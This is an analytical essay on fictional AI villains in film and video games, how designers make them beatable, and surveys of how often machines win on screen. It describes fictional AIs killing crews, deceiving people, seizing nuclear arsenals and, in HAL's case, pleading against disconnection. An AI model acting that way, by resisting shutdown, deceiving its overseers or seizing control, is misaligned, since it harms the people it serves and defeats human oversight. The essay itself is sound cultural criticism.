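PAL, the voice assistant in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, comes closer than most film machines to a quick victory. After its inventor throws it aside on stage at the launch of his new household robots, it has the robots round up humanity. The robots can fly and are far stronger than people, and they catch nearly everyone on Earth to pack into pods and launch into space.

The same robots short-circuit when they see Monchi, the Mitchells' pug, because they can't tell whether he is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. The family's father eventually plays one of his daughter Katie's home-made films of Monchi on the screens at PAL's headquarters, and many of the robots collapse. PAL itself is still in a phone, and Katie destroys it by dropping the phone into a glass of water.

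The joke exaggerates a weakness that real image-recognition software had, and the film offers no further explanation. The blind spot is fatal only because all the robots share it, so a trick that stops one stops the rest. PAL is otherwise fairly shrewd about people. It gets the better of the father for a while by playing him a recording in which Katie admits she was only pretending to believe in him. An Associated Press guide to AI films, carried by WTOP, credits the victory to "a flawed, funny family and their dog", and this is roughly the film's moral, since the Mitchells are too odd for an orderly machine to predict.

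HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), fails to foresee how much a desperate man will risk. HAL controls the ship's doors and life support, and it learns by reading lips that the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, may disconnect it. It kills Poole during a spacewalk. While Bowman is outside in a small pod, trying to recover the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three crew members in hibernation.

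Bowman has left the ship without his helmet, and HAL refuses to let him back in. When Bowman threatens to use the emergency airlock, HAL remarks that he will find this difficult without a helmet. HAL has thought of the route and dismissed it. Bowman then blows the pod's hatch, shoots through the vacuum into the airlock and closes the outer door by hand.

### Talk at the decisive moment

Once Bowman is back on board, HAL does nothing except talk. As he walks to the room that holds its memory, HAL asks what he thinks he is doing and suggests that he take a stress pill and think things over. It admits to some poor decisions and promises to do better. Bowman pulls out its memory units one by one, while HAL says it is afraid and can feel its mind going.

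HAL may plead with Bowman because it has no other way to stop him, whereas most villains who talk at this point could be killing the hero instead. Bowman has put on a helmet, so cutting off the ship's air would no longer work, and the film doesn't show any other weapon inside the ship that HAL could use. The film is less clear about why HAL turned on the crew. After HAL falls silent, a recorded message reveals that HAL alone on board had known the mission's real purpose, and many viewers blame the strain of keeping that secret.

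### A secret the heroes hold

The Entity, the villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, may be the most powerful machine in any of these stories, and its writers needed several of these devices at once to beat it. It begins as a cyber weapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. At the start of *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), it tricks the crew into hitting the submarine with its own torpedo, then disappears into the world's networks. It can enter defence, intelligence and financial systems, copy voices over the radio and predict what people will do. By *The Final Reckoning* (2025), it is taking over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, and it has human followers in sensitive posts.

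The Entity's weakness is a copy of its source code, which lies in a locked chamber of the sunken *Sevastopol*. Whoever has the code can control the Entity or destroy it. A key in two halves opens the chamber. The Entity has no body, so it relies on a human agent, Gabriel, to get the key. Gabriel gets it, but Ethan Hunt, the series' hero, steals it from his pocket during a fight on top of a train.

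The Entity's ability to predict people's actions doesn't help it either. It predicts that Gabriel's lieutenant, Paris, will betray him because Hunt spared her life, so Gabriel tries to kill her. She survives and does betray him, telling Hunt that the key belongs to the submarine.

In the second film, the Entity tells Hunt how it plans to survive a nuclear war, which gives his team a way to trap it. It means to start the war and needs to move into a secure data bunker in South Africa to survive, so it demands that Hunt get it in. Hunt's friend Luther Stickell has meanwhile written hostile software, the "Poison Pill", in a laboratory cut off from every network. Hunt dives to the wreck for the module that holds the source code and, after a chase between two biplanes, plugs the Poison Pill into it. At the bunker, his team has prepared a drive to catch the Entity, which flees into it moments before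 the missiles would have launched.

Much of this follows from a consistent rule that the Entity can reach only what is connected. The heroes therefore work with things that aren't, such as a metal key, a wreck on the seabed and the wreck's coordinates, which an exiled CIA analyst has memorised. The rule doesn't explain why the Entity plans a nuclear war, which would destroy the networks it lives in and drive it into a single building, where its enemies could wait for it. It would have been much harder to beat if it had done nothing.

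The Entity, the AI villain in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, has no body to hit, so the films give Ethan Hunt human opponents. He fights Gabriel, Paris and a fanatic on a submarine, and in the final chase he and Gabriel compete for a small device.

### The deaths before the victory

Humans usually win only in the last act of these stories. *Terminator 2* opens with three billion people already dead in Skynet's war.

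| Story | Deaths before the victory | What the heroes win |
|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Many people in 1984, and a nuclear war still to come | Sarah and her unborn son survive |
| *Terminator 2* | Three billion, in the future that the killers come from | A chance that the war will not happen |
| "The Changeling" | Four billion aliens and four guards | The ship survives and Earth is safe |
| "The Ultimate Computer" | 53 people on one ship, everyone on another, and others | The *Enterprise* survives, out of action |
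| *2001* | Four of a crew of five | Bowman survives, alone |
| *WarGames* | None | No war |
| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* | None on screen | The captives go free |
| *Age of Ultron* | One hero and an unstated number of others, with a city destroyed | Humanity survives |
| The two *Mission: Impossible* films | A submarine's crew, two of Hunt's closest allies and others | No nuclear launch |

*The Terminator* ends with the smallest of these victories. Sarah has destroyed one machine, but she knows that the war is coming. Skynet loses that war, but only after nuclear weapons have done most of their damage. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes try to undo all of those deaths, which a real society could not do.

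Audiences may not feel these losses much, because most happen offstage or in the past. The novelist Keith DeCandido, reviewing "The Changeling" in 2015, disliked the crew's calm after billions of deaths and Kirk's closing joke about his "son" Nomad. The exceptions are *WarGames*, a thriller in which the machine means no harm, and *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, a family cartoon.

*WarGames* also had an effect that critics of beatable machines would welcome. According to WTOP, President Reagan watched it the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was. They decided it wasn't far-fetched at all, and early rules for protecting government computers followed.

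### Is an abstract machine a dull opponent?

The filmmakers thought of the Entity fairly late in making *Dead Reckoning*, after Nicholas Hoult, whom they had first cast as the villain, left the production. A villain with no face was hard to put on screen. At a test screening, the director Edgar Wright asked about a sound cue that would tell the audience when the Entity was present, and the film's director, Christopher McQuarrie, and its star, Tom Cruise, then created one.

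Engadget's *Mission: Impossible should never have gone full sci-fi* complains that the Entity needed long explanations that slowed the story, whereas earlier films in the series could send Hunt after some vaguely defined object and get on with the stunts. Characters insist that the Entity can reshape the truth and has inspired a cult, but the films never show how this affects ordinary people. Engadget also found Cruise's display of how much his hero has suffered "as dull as yet another world-ending AI villain".

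The Washington Examiner's *Mission: Impossible 8 is an artificial intelligence-obsessed mess* is just as critical of the plot, but it praises the stunts for creating real tension even though viewers know Cruise will survive them. In that account, the tension comes from Cruise hanging off a plane, and the Entity adds very little to it.

Criticism of abstract villains extends beyond one series. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?*, which draws on an article in The Hollywood Reporter, argues that film-makers struggle to turn an AI into a fresh character. HAL had a red eye in 1968, and the Entity is a swirl of blue light. No Film School says "audiences just don't care" when characters warn that a machine is too clever to outthink. It adds that people now ask chatbots for help with a CV or a cake recipe, and find it hard to fear them.

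Recent ticket sales seem to support this, but those of *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning* don't show that the Entity kept people away. Slashdot's *Hollywood's AI Bet Isn't Paying Off*, a summary of a 2026 WIRED article, lists *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and *The Final Reckoning* among the disappointments of 2025, and adds *Mercy*, a January 2026 thriller in which an AI judge tries Chris Pratt's character. *The Final Reckoning* disappointed mainly in comparison with its cost of $300 million to $400 million. It took $598.8 million worldwide, slightly more than *Dead Reckoning*, and had the best opening weekend in the series. *Dead Reckoning* won very good reviews, and its takings fell by 65% in its second weekend, when *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* opened.

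*M3GAN 2.0* is better evidence that a larger scale can hurt a film. The first film kept a murderous doll mostly inside one house in Seattle. KQED describes a sequel with two AI robots, a vault heist, a power grid disaster and the fate of the planet at stake, and is unsure whether it is an upgrade. No Film School recommends a smaller scale. HAL threatened only his own crew, and No Film School found him frightening because he seemed to be having a breakdown. It suggests giving an AI villain beliefs and an emotion behind the evil, or making it stand for something else, such as corporate greed.

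Chris Weitz, who wrote and directed *AfrAId* (2024), says in an NZ Herald article on evil AI in fiction that he started with the way companies exploit personal data and settled on a malicious AI only after software such as ChatGPT appeared. He thinks turning fears about technology into a person is one way to come to grips with them. In the same article, Dana Calacci, who studies human-centred AI at Penn State University, argues for the opposite approach. Nobody learns why Michael Myers kills in *Halloween* or why the birds attack in *The Birds*, and she thinks AI is unnerving in the same way because it acts without any motive people can see.

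Nomad supports Calacci's view. It is a talking cylinder with no face or feelings, acting on a mistaken instruction, and Atkinson found the episode absolutely compelling. She was impressed that something able to wipe out whole planets was "right there on the ship", floating down the corridors among the crew. The Entity could also end the world, but it is almost never in the same room as its victims.

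If studios follow the advice to make AI villains smaller, more emotional and easier to understand, their films may well improve. The villains would also become more like human criminals, whom audiences can already imagine beating.

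## How do video games build machine opponents that players can beat?

Game designers have to build an opponent that seems dangerous but that thousands of players, some of them unskilled, can beat for themselves, whereas a screenwriter can simply decide that the hero wins. Programmers have written openly about how they build such opponents, so understanding their motives takes less guesswork than understanding those of film-makers.

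In games, "AI" usually means the code that controls the characters the player doesn't. In *Should the Monster Play Fair?* (2020), the media scholar Švelch explains that commercial games tend to give these characters fixed rules instead of letting them learn, because rules leave the designers in control. An enemy is meant to entertain players with a suitable challenge, so a program that always won would be a failure.

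### Mistakes on purpose

The programmer Lars Lidén collected the basic tricks in a 2003 book chapter, "Artificial Stupidity: The Art of Intentional Mistakes". Laird and Jamin's *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a set of slides for a University of Michigan course, condenses his advice into 11 rules, most of which apply to gunfights.

When an enemy soldier first sees the player, he should run for cover instead of shooting, which gives the player time to react. Before he fires, he should shout or make some other noise, especially if he is behind the player. His first shot should miss, and so should many later ones, so that the player faces heavy fire but takes little damage. In *Half-Life* (1998), enemy fire could spread by as much as 40 degrees. If a whole squad has a clear shot, only a couple of its members should attack at a time while the rest reload or change position.

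The soldier should also have planned weaknesses, such as standing still before he attacks or reacting slowly to an attack from behind. He should sometimes walk into a trip mine, even if the program has its location. Laird and Jamin describe machine opponents as "babysitters, not ruthless opponents". When the player is close to death, the enemies should ease off and become easier to kill, so that she feels she has achieved something.

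Lidén's first rule is that the program shouldn't cheat, for example by knowing where the player is without seeing her. Laird and Jamin say cheating is acceptable if the player can't detect it. Racing games often cheat to keep the race close, slowing cars ahead of the player and speeding up those behind. Players who notice can exploit this by driving slowly until the last stretch.

Some designers have turned the rule that enemies attack a few at a time into an algorithm. Packt's *Building a fighting circle*, a programming tutorial, adapts one from *Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning* (2012). Each enemy and each kind of attack has a weight, and the player has a limited capacity for both. A manager program allows an attack only if it fits within the remaining capacity. If the player's capacity for attacks is 10 and a giant is using 6, a second giant has to wait, but a goblin whose attack weighs 3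 can strike. Limiting attacks is easy to get wrong. A developer quoted by the trade publication Game Developer found that *Mark of Kri* and *Genji* felt a bit artificial because one enemy would attack several times while the others watched.

In *Game AI Pro*, a collection of articles for game programmers, "artificial stupidity" also means something programmers want to avoid, which is choosing an action that looks obviously wrong. *Trigens Can't Swim* (Pinchbeck, 2008) gives examples of both kinds from the shooter *Far Cry* (2004). The game's mutant apes drown in shallow water, which helps the player win, and players accept this because they don't expect apes to swim. Its human mercenaries can swim, but they tread water in a group while someone shoots at them from the shore. This also helps the player, but it ruins the illusion.

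### Looking intelligent

*Halo* (2001) is a shooter in which a human soldier fights an alliance of aliens. In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer explained how the studio Bungie designed these enemies. They said they didn't know how to make an enemy intelligent, but could offer tips on making one appear so.

Bungie relied on playtests, for which it invited 25 to 35 people who had never played the game, let them play for an hour and then surveyed them. In one early session, more than half asked whether they could stop and go home. Butcher and Griesemer compared the survey answers from a session with weak enemies to those from a session with tough ones.

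| Players' answers | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

Butcher and Griesemer concluded that players take tougher enemies for smarter ones. The main change seems to have been how long the enemies survived, but their account doesn't list everything that differed between the sessions. Something else may have improved, since slightly fewer people found the tough enemies too hard. The groups were also small. In a group of 25, the 8% who thought the weak enemies very intelligent would be two people. Still, nobody who faced the tough enemies called them unintelligent.

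Players often missed real changes in behaviour. In Halo, the aliens' foot soldiers, the Grunts, run away when their leader dies. At first nobody noticed, so Bungie made every Grunt flee every time, waving its arms and screaming. About half the time, one of them also shouts "Leader Dead, Run Away!" Butcher and Griesemer guessed that fewer than a third of players ever connected the fleeing to the leader's death.

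Players also disliked some of the help they got. Early versions of the enemies paused briefly before recognising the player, so that she could attack first or retreat. Testers thought the pause was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it. *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (Wu, 2007), a post on a fan site, reports that *Halo 3* brought the pause back for alien snipers, who had been one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2*, and that they became far more enjoyable to fight.

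Each enemy in *Halo* acts only on what it has seen, heard or touched, so a player can fool it. Bungie also dropped random behaviour and made the enemies react to the player consistently, because players couldn't learn from actions they didn't understand. In a 2008 talk, Bungie's Damian Isla said the system was meant to create "a player experience", not true artificial intelligence (reported in Kumar, 2008).

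The playtests suggest one way games could mislead people more than films do. The tough enemies seemed cleverer, yet 92% of players thought the difficulty was about right. A player could easily believe she had outwitted an intelligent opponent, when its designers had made it look intelligent and arranged for her to win.

### A hunter that has to search

Players of *Alien: Isolation* (2014) can't kill its monster. They play Amanda Ripley, the daughter of the heroine of the film *Alien*, on a space station where the creature hunts her and kills her with a single blow. She can hide, distract it and eventually scare it off for a while. The creature is an animal in the story, but the program that controls it is a good example of how designers restrain a machine opponent that could otherwise win at any time.

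Game Developer's *The Perfect Organism*, which draws on a talk by the game's lead AI programmer, Andy Bray, describes this program as having two parts. The first, the director, always has the player's location. The second controls the alien's body and has to find her with simulated senses. It can detect footsteps and gunshots, and her motion tracker from about 1.5 metres away. It also has a kind of short-range sight behind its back, so she can't avoid it by walking close behind.

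The director occasionally gives the alien a hint about where to look. The director also keeps a score called the menace gauge, which rises when the alien is a short walk from the player, when she can see it, or when her tracker shows that it is close and can reach her quickly. Once the score peaks, the director sends the alien away, often into the air vents. Bray reasoned that players who are terrified all the time will give up. The break also gives them a chance to make progress.

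The alien searches less efficiently than it could. It visits every point on its list, but not by the shortest route, and it sometimes doubles back as if unsure. Designers also marked places where it never looks, to avoid unfair deaths. Programmers wrote some behaviours in advance and locked them until certain conditions were met, which makes the alien seem to learn. For example, it starts checking lockers after the player has hidden in them repeatedly. None of the conditions involves the player's death, because the alien might then gain an advantage from a mistake the player never understood.

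The alien program has all the information it would need to kill the player within minutes. The designers withhold most of that information from the part of the program that hunts, and they end the hunt when the alien is doing too well. A capable adversary would have no reason to accept either restriction.

Švelch studied how players discussed the alien on internet forums. Some cared mainly about how it felt to be hunted and accepted the tricks. Others expected it to behave like a real animal and thought it was unfair for the game to give it information it could not have sensed. Both groups judged a monster meant to be terrifying by whether it gave them a fair chance.

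### Perfect machines that lose

The alien can't talk. Some of the best-known villains in games are machines that tell the player how inferior she is, and lose anyway.

In *System Shock* (1994), the player is a hacker who, in return for an implant, removes the ethical limits from SHODAN, the computer that runs a space station. He wakes after six months of healing to find that SHODAN has killed the crew or turned them into mutants and cyborgs. She regards herself as a goddess and humans as insects. In *System Shock 2* (1999), she calls the player "a pathetic creature of meat and bone".

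SHODAN controls the station's doors, cameras and robots, but she tries her plans one at a time, and the hacker can stop each of them. She prepares to fire a mining laser at Earth, then to release a virus, then to copy herself into Earth's computer networks. The hacker stops the last plan by blowing up the station's antennas. On each deck, he can open sealed doors by smashing cameras and computer nodes, which weakens her control. Her machines turn dead humans into cyborgs, but once he finds the right switch, they bring him back to life instead. He finally destroys her in cyberspace.

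*Portal* (2007) makes a joke of this convention. GLaDOS, the computer in charge of a deserted laboratory, makes a woman called Chell solve 19 test chambers with a gun that opens linked holes in walls and floors. GLaDOS praises her, insults her and promises her cake. After the last test, GLaDOS tries to drop Chell into a fire, but Chell escapes with the gun, a powerful tool that GLaDOS gave her and spent the tests teaching her to use.

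In the final fight of *Portal*, GLaDOS releases a nerve gas that will kill Chell in about six minutes, then fires rockets at her. Chell opens portals that send the rockets back into GLaDOS, knocks parts off her and burns them. GLaDOS could have won by putting the rocket launcher away and waiting for the gas to work. Players seem happy to accept this, because they need the rockets to solve the puzzle and have spent hours learning to solve such puzzles.

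A villain's claims about its own intelligence have little to do with how hard it is to beat. Writers made SHODAN and GLaDOS sound superior, but the games' designers still gave the player a way through every room.

### Opponents trained to win

In 2006, the researchers Gorman and Humphrys, whom Pinchbeck quotes, complained that competent players could easily beat computer-controlled opponents, even though the opponents often had abilities far beyond those of humans. Researchers who build programs to win have had very different results.

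OpenAI Five was a program that played *Dota 2*, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself based on the rewards they bring. It began by playing almost at random against copies of itself, and over ten months it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of *Dota*. It lost two exhibition matches against strong human teams in August 2018. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

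OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for a few days. Nobody had adjusted the system to make it enjoyable to play against, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and do without some of its items and abilities, and most of the system's opponents were far weaker than OG.

In October 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with limits on how fast it could act. In 2022, Meta's Cicero placed in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league for *Diplomacy*, in which players have to negotiate with one another. Researchers have found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, but an ordinary player is unlikely to find them by chance. Later work turned to general-purpose models not trained for one particular game,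 such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, slowly and with help from extra software.

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing program trained to win. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four leading human drivers by 104 points to 52. When Sony brought it to *Gran Turismo 7* in 2023, players could race it at beginner, intermediate or expert level. They could also race it in an identical car.

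### What players may take from winning

Players know that someone designed the game to be winnable. Švelch notes that fairness in games is usually understood as the designer's promise that, with enough practice, players will become good enough to overcome the challenges. Players who beat SHODAN therefore have good reason not to conclude that they could beat a real machine like her. Cinema audiences also expect the hero to win, but players choose the difficulty from a menu, and many have lost badly to a chess program on its highest setting.

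But players could still pick up a habit that doesn't depend on believing the story. Most games let them try again after they die, with everything they learned from the last attempt. If a player has a chance p of beating an opponent on each try, her chance of beating it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A player with a 5% chance of winning each attempt has a 92% chance of winning at least once in 50 tries, even if she never improves. She remembers a hard opponent that she eventually beat, although it killed her nearly every time. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that there would be no second attempt against a superintelligence, the relevant figure is her 5% chance of winning on a single try.

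No published experiment appears to have measured whether playing against a beatable machine changes people's estimates of what real AI can do. Švelch's forum study examined how players understood one monster, and Bungie's surveys covered only the enemies in *Halo*. Players know that games are meant to be winnable, which may protect them from drawing the wrong lesson about real AI, but nobody seems to have tested that either.

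## How often does the machine lose in films?

Famous examples can't show how often machines lose, because anyone can choose examples that suit an argument. Several people have counted AI films, but most didn't record who wins.

In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, the science fiction author Jason Boyd sorted 157 films by what the AI finally does to humanity. In 81 "threat averted" films, the AI becomes dangerous but somebody stops it. In 56 "no doom" films, AI appears but doesn't cause a catastrophe that could end humanity. In the other 20, which he calls "full doom", the AI wins in some lasting way, by wiping people out, enslaving them or ruling them for good.

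Machines win in about 13% of all 157 films. But 56 of those are "no doom" films such as *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his operating system and nobody has to fight it. In the other 101 films, humans stop the threat 80% of the time and the machine wins 20% of the time.

Boyd's article has some inconsistent figures and missing information. At one point it gives the size of the set as 61 films rather than 157, and it describes full doom as the outcome in "roughly one in nine", although 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight. It defines a fourth category, for films that end with the threat still active, but gives no total for it. Boyd also gives no rule for choosing the films.

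More seriously, his labels mix up who wins with how badly the world has suffered. He counts *9* (2009) and *Oblivion* (2013) as full doom because machines have already devastated humanity, yet the heroes of both films destroy the machine responsible. He puts *WALL-E* under no doom, although its captain has to switch off a hostile autopilot.

Reclassifying a few films wouldn't overturn the main result. For machines to win in more than half of the 101 films, Boyd would need to have misclassified at least 31 of the 81 in which humans stop the threat. His choice of films is a bigger worry. A list built from well-known titles may miss obscure films with bleaker endings, since, as he points out, films that end in total doom are hard to turn into franchises.

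### Villains and futures

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* covers far more films but addresses a simpler question. Daniel Parris, who writes the newsletter, trained a model to find the AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and label them friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade. It is villainous about half the time, a share that has stayed constant for 70 years. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* reaches a similar conclusion by interpreting films instead of counting them. The fear of AI hardly changes as its setting moves from the Cold War to video games and the internet.

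Parris reads his result as roughly a 50% chance that AI "will seek our annihilation". His labels don't support that, because a villain may want to kill only one family. They also don't record whether the villain succeeds. He doesn't report how often the model's labels were right, and some films don't fit a single label. As he notes, *Terminator 2* has a heroic machine fighting an evil one.

For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched IMDb for films about robots and AI and found 113. They fed 565 pages of synopses into a program that groups passages by the words they share. It classified 73% of the passages into six groups. The largest, which the researchers named "antagonist", held 27% of the classified passages.

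That doesn't mean AI is the antagonist in 27% of the films. The group's distinguishing words include "shoot", "gun", "door" and "truck", and one of its sample passages describes RoboCop, the hero of his film, in a gunfight with a human criminal. *The Matrix* falls mainly into a different group, "rule", although its machines have enslaved humanity. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer takes over the world, falls into "institution". A machine that already controls everything has little need to chase people, so the most successful machines tend to fall outside the group that sounds most hostile.

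Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, examined the futures depicted in 169 films from 1927 to 2026. The films come from 31 countries and are in 21 languages. His article, *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, appeared in Future of Being Human in May 2026. He built and coded the set of films with Anthropic's AI programming assistant, Claude Code, which he calls his "not-always-reliable research assistant".

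Maynard found that 32% of the films show a dystopia, 22% a continuation of the present with AI added, and 12% a gradual improvement, which he calls "protopia". The share of dystopias has fallen over time, and American films were the least dystopian of the five countries and regions he compared. He says the work isn't yet of publication quality and that someone else might classify the films differently. He has put the data online so others can check it.

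The category closest to a machine victory is "supersession", in which AI defeats, displaces or confines humans and the film treats this as a loss. In a dystopia, people suffer in a worse world, but AI hasn't replaced them. Maynard's commentary gives shares for only three of his eight futures. The other five, including supersession, make up the remaining 34%. Supersession accounts for at most 22% of the films, because that is the share of continuation, the second most common future.

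Even an exact figure for supersession wouldn't be enough to work out how many machines lose. Maynard labels each film's portrayal of AI separately, and he labels a threatening AI a "risk" even if the heroes defeat it. He describes films that combine a risky AI with a continuation of the present as counterintuitive, but that is a normal ending for a thriller, in which the machine attacks, the heroes destroy it and life goes on.

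### Lessons for real life

Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a series on his blog about technology in science fiction, comes closest to addressing what audiences might learn. It covered 120 films and television series at one stage, 103 of them made at least partly in the United States. Noessel scored each from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). The *Terminator* series starts at −2 and rises once Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a good robot, while the *Transformers* series gets 0 because its good machines balance its bad ones. The average score was slightly below zero.

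He also found that screen AIs are far more often of roughly human ability than superintelligent. A story isn't unrealistic just because humans beat a machine of human ability, so a count of defeated machines shows a distortion only if the machines were supposed to be much cleverer than their opponents.

Noessel then listed what *Untold AI* calls "takeaways", or what an audience could reasonably presume about real AI from a story. In the posts gathered under *Untold AI video*, he compared them with recommendations from manifestos by groups concerned with AI. He found 22 of the recommendations reflected on screen and 27 missing, including better methods for evaluating risk and ways to measure when an AI is becoming dangerous.

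Twelve takeaways matched nothing in the manifestos. One is that AI will not be able to fool people, which Noessel thinks undermines the scepticism people will need. This resembles the complaint about beatable machines, because someone who believes it would underrate an opponent that can hide its aims. However, he found that recent films and series increasingly show AI deceiving people.

None of Noessel's takeaways concerns whether humans could defeat a hostile AI, so his comparison isn't a direct test of the complaint. He matched stories to recommendations himself and describes the process as interpretation, not science. He gave each title a point for every takeaway that matched a recommendation, subtracted five for every myth, and multiplied the total by the title's review score on Rotten Tomatoes. *The Terminator* came eighth. Noessel credits it with showing the danger of a machine that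 nobody can switch off and whose goals leave out human welfare. Like Slow Boring's defence of the film, this is about why a machine would be dangerous, not how the fight would go.

### Three separate variables

The kind of future a film shows, who its villain is and who wins can vary independently. In *9*, the heroes destroy the machine, but humanity is already extinct. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot kills her maker, locks up the man who helped her and walks free, while the world outside carries on as before. The published counts differ in which of these features they measure.

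| Count | State of the future | Whether AI is the villain | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Partly | Partly, as a threat to humanity | Yes |
| Future of Being Human | Yes | Partly, as "risk" | No |
| Stat Significant | No | Yes | No |
| Peiro and colleagues | No | Partly, through words for combat | No |
| *Untold AI* | No | Partly, through tone and lessons | No |

A table of AI films at the University of Edinburgh records each machine's body, attitude, role and level of mind, but not who wins.

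The classification below is the author's own, not a published count. It sorts ten widely seen films with a hostile machine by how they end. "Destroyed" includes machines that the heroes switch off or trap. "Persuaded or reconciled" means that the machine changes its mind or accepts a truce. "Humans survive a catastrophe" means that the machine's attack succeeds and it remains active, but some people survive. "Prevails" means that the machine keeps control or gets what it wanted.

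| Film | Outcome | State of the world at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Destroyed | No harm beyond the ship |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Persuaded or reconciled | Unchanged |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Destroyed | Nuclear war still to come |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Destroyed | Peace, with the future uncertain |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Prevails | Machines hold most of humanity captive |
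| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Humans survive a catastrophe | Nuclear war has begun |
| *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) | Persuaded or reconciled | A truce between humans and machines |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Prevails | Unchanged |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Destroyed | One city lost |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Destroyed | No nuclear war |

Heroes destroy the machine in five of the ten films. In two more, it changes its mind or accepts a truce, for a total of seven, close to Boyd's 80%. But ten hand-picked films can't establish a rate, and some of the labels are debatable. *The Terminator* could count as a catastrophe that humans survive, since its heroine knows the war is coming. Boyd classifies *Terminator 3* as full doom. *The Matrix* ends with its hero promising to free people, so a more hopeful viewer might say the contest is still open.

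### Franchises and audience size

How sequels are counted can change the result as much as the label given to any single film. Five of the ten films belong to the *Terminator* and *Matrix* series. If each series counts as one story, the ten films become seven stories, and the totals depend on which film represents each series.

| Counting rule | Destroyed | Persuaded or reconciled | Humans survive a catastrophe | Prevails |
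|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every film | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| First film of each series | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Last listed film of each series | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The machine prevails in 29% of the stories under one rule and 14% under the other.

Long film series also skew published samples. The list of 113 films used by Peiro and colleagues includes ten *Star Wars* films, six *Terminator* films and five *Transformers* films, nearly a fifth of the total. *Star Wars* dominates their "support" group, in which AI helps humans, and *Terminator* dominates the "antagonist" group. The sizes of the two groups therefore depend partly on how many sequels studios made.

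Whether to count sequels separately depends on the purpose of the count. Counting a series once is reasonable when studying what writers choose, because a sequel usually inherits its villain. A study of what audiences learn should include every film, since people who watch several *Terminator* films see machines beaten several times.

A study of what writers invent can count each film equally, but a study of what viewers learn should give popular films more weight. Maynard points out that a Hollywood blockbuster probably has far more influence than a small independent film, and leaves that analysis for later. *Age of Ultron* took about $1.4 billion worldwide and *Ex Machina* less than $40 million. If films counted in proportion to their takings, Ultron's defeat would count at least 35 times as much as the robot's escape in *Ex Machina*.

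Box-office takings are an imperfect measure of a film's audience, because ticket prices rise and many people watch films at home. *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* reached most of its audience through Netflix, so based on its box office, it would seem that almost nobody saw it. Stat Significant ranks the influence of AI films by how often other Wikipedia pages link to them, which favours films that people write about. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024), a study of science fiction in general, takes the top 200 films and television shows of each decade. This keeps obscure titles from dominating the result, but a cut-off alone gives a huge hit no more weight than the title in 200th place.

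To test whether it matters how far back a viewer's knowledge goes, Noessel compared a film buff who had seen everything since *Metropolis* (1927) with an ordinary viewer who remembered only the past 35 years. After 2003, when *Terminator 3* and two *Matrix* sequels came out, the average tone of the films was darker for the ordinary viewer than for the buff. The gap was never large, and by 2017 it had almost disappeared.

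Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for who wins. Weighting films by audience size might raise the share of beaten machines, since Boyd finds that films, especially mainstream ones, seldom deny the audience a clean victory. But *The Matrix* and *Terminator 3* were large hits, so the effect may be smaller than the contrast between Ultron and *Ex Machina* suggests.

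## What happens in stories where the machine wins?

Of the films Boyd counted in which AI endangers humanity, the machine wins in about a fifth, and such endings are older than sound film. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out the human race before the final act.

The play is set on an island where a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers out of synthetic flesh. The robots are cheap, and within ten years the world's economy depends on them and human births are falling. When the robots revolt, the managers barricade themselves in the factory and discuss whether it would have been safer to build robots of different nationalities who couldn't understand one another. They hope to trade the secret formula for making robots for their lives, but Helena, the general manager's wife, has burned it. The robots storm the building and kill everyone except Alquist,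 the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

Now that the audience knows the robots have won, Čapek makes it wonder whether they will die out, because they can't make more of their kind without the formula. Their government searches the world for other human survivors, finds none, and begs Alquist to rediscover the formula, even if he has to dissect robots. He knows too little biochemistry to succeed. Then two robots fall in love, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist decides that they are a new Adam and Eve and leaves the world to them.

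Čapek thought R.U.R. was partly a comedy and its ending hopeful, because humanity would survive in another form. He was disappointed that many critics called it pessimistic. English-speaking critics had some reason to, since the English stage version cut much of the last act, including most of Alquist's final speech. The play still drew audiences. It ran for 184 performances in New York from October 1922, and by 1923 it had been translated into 30 languages.

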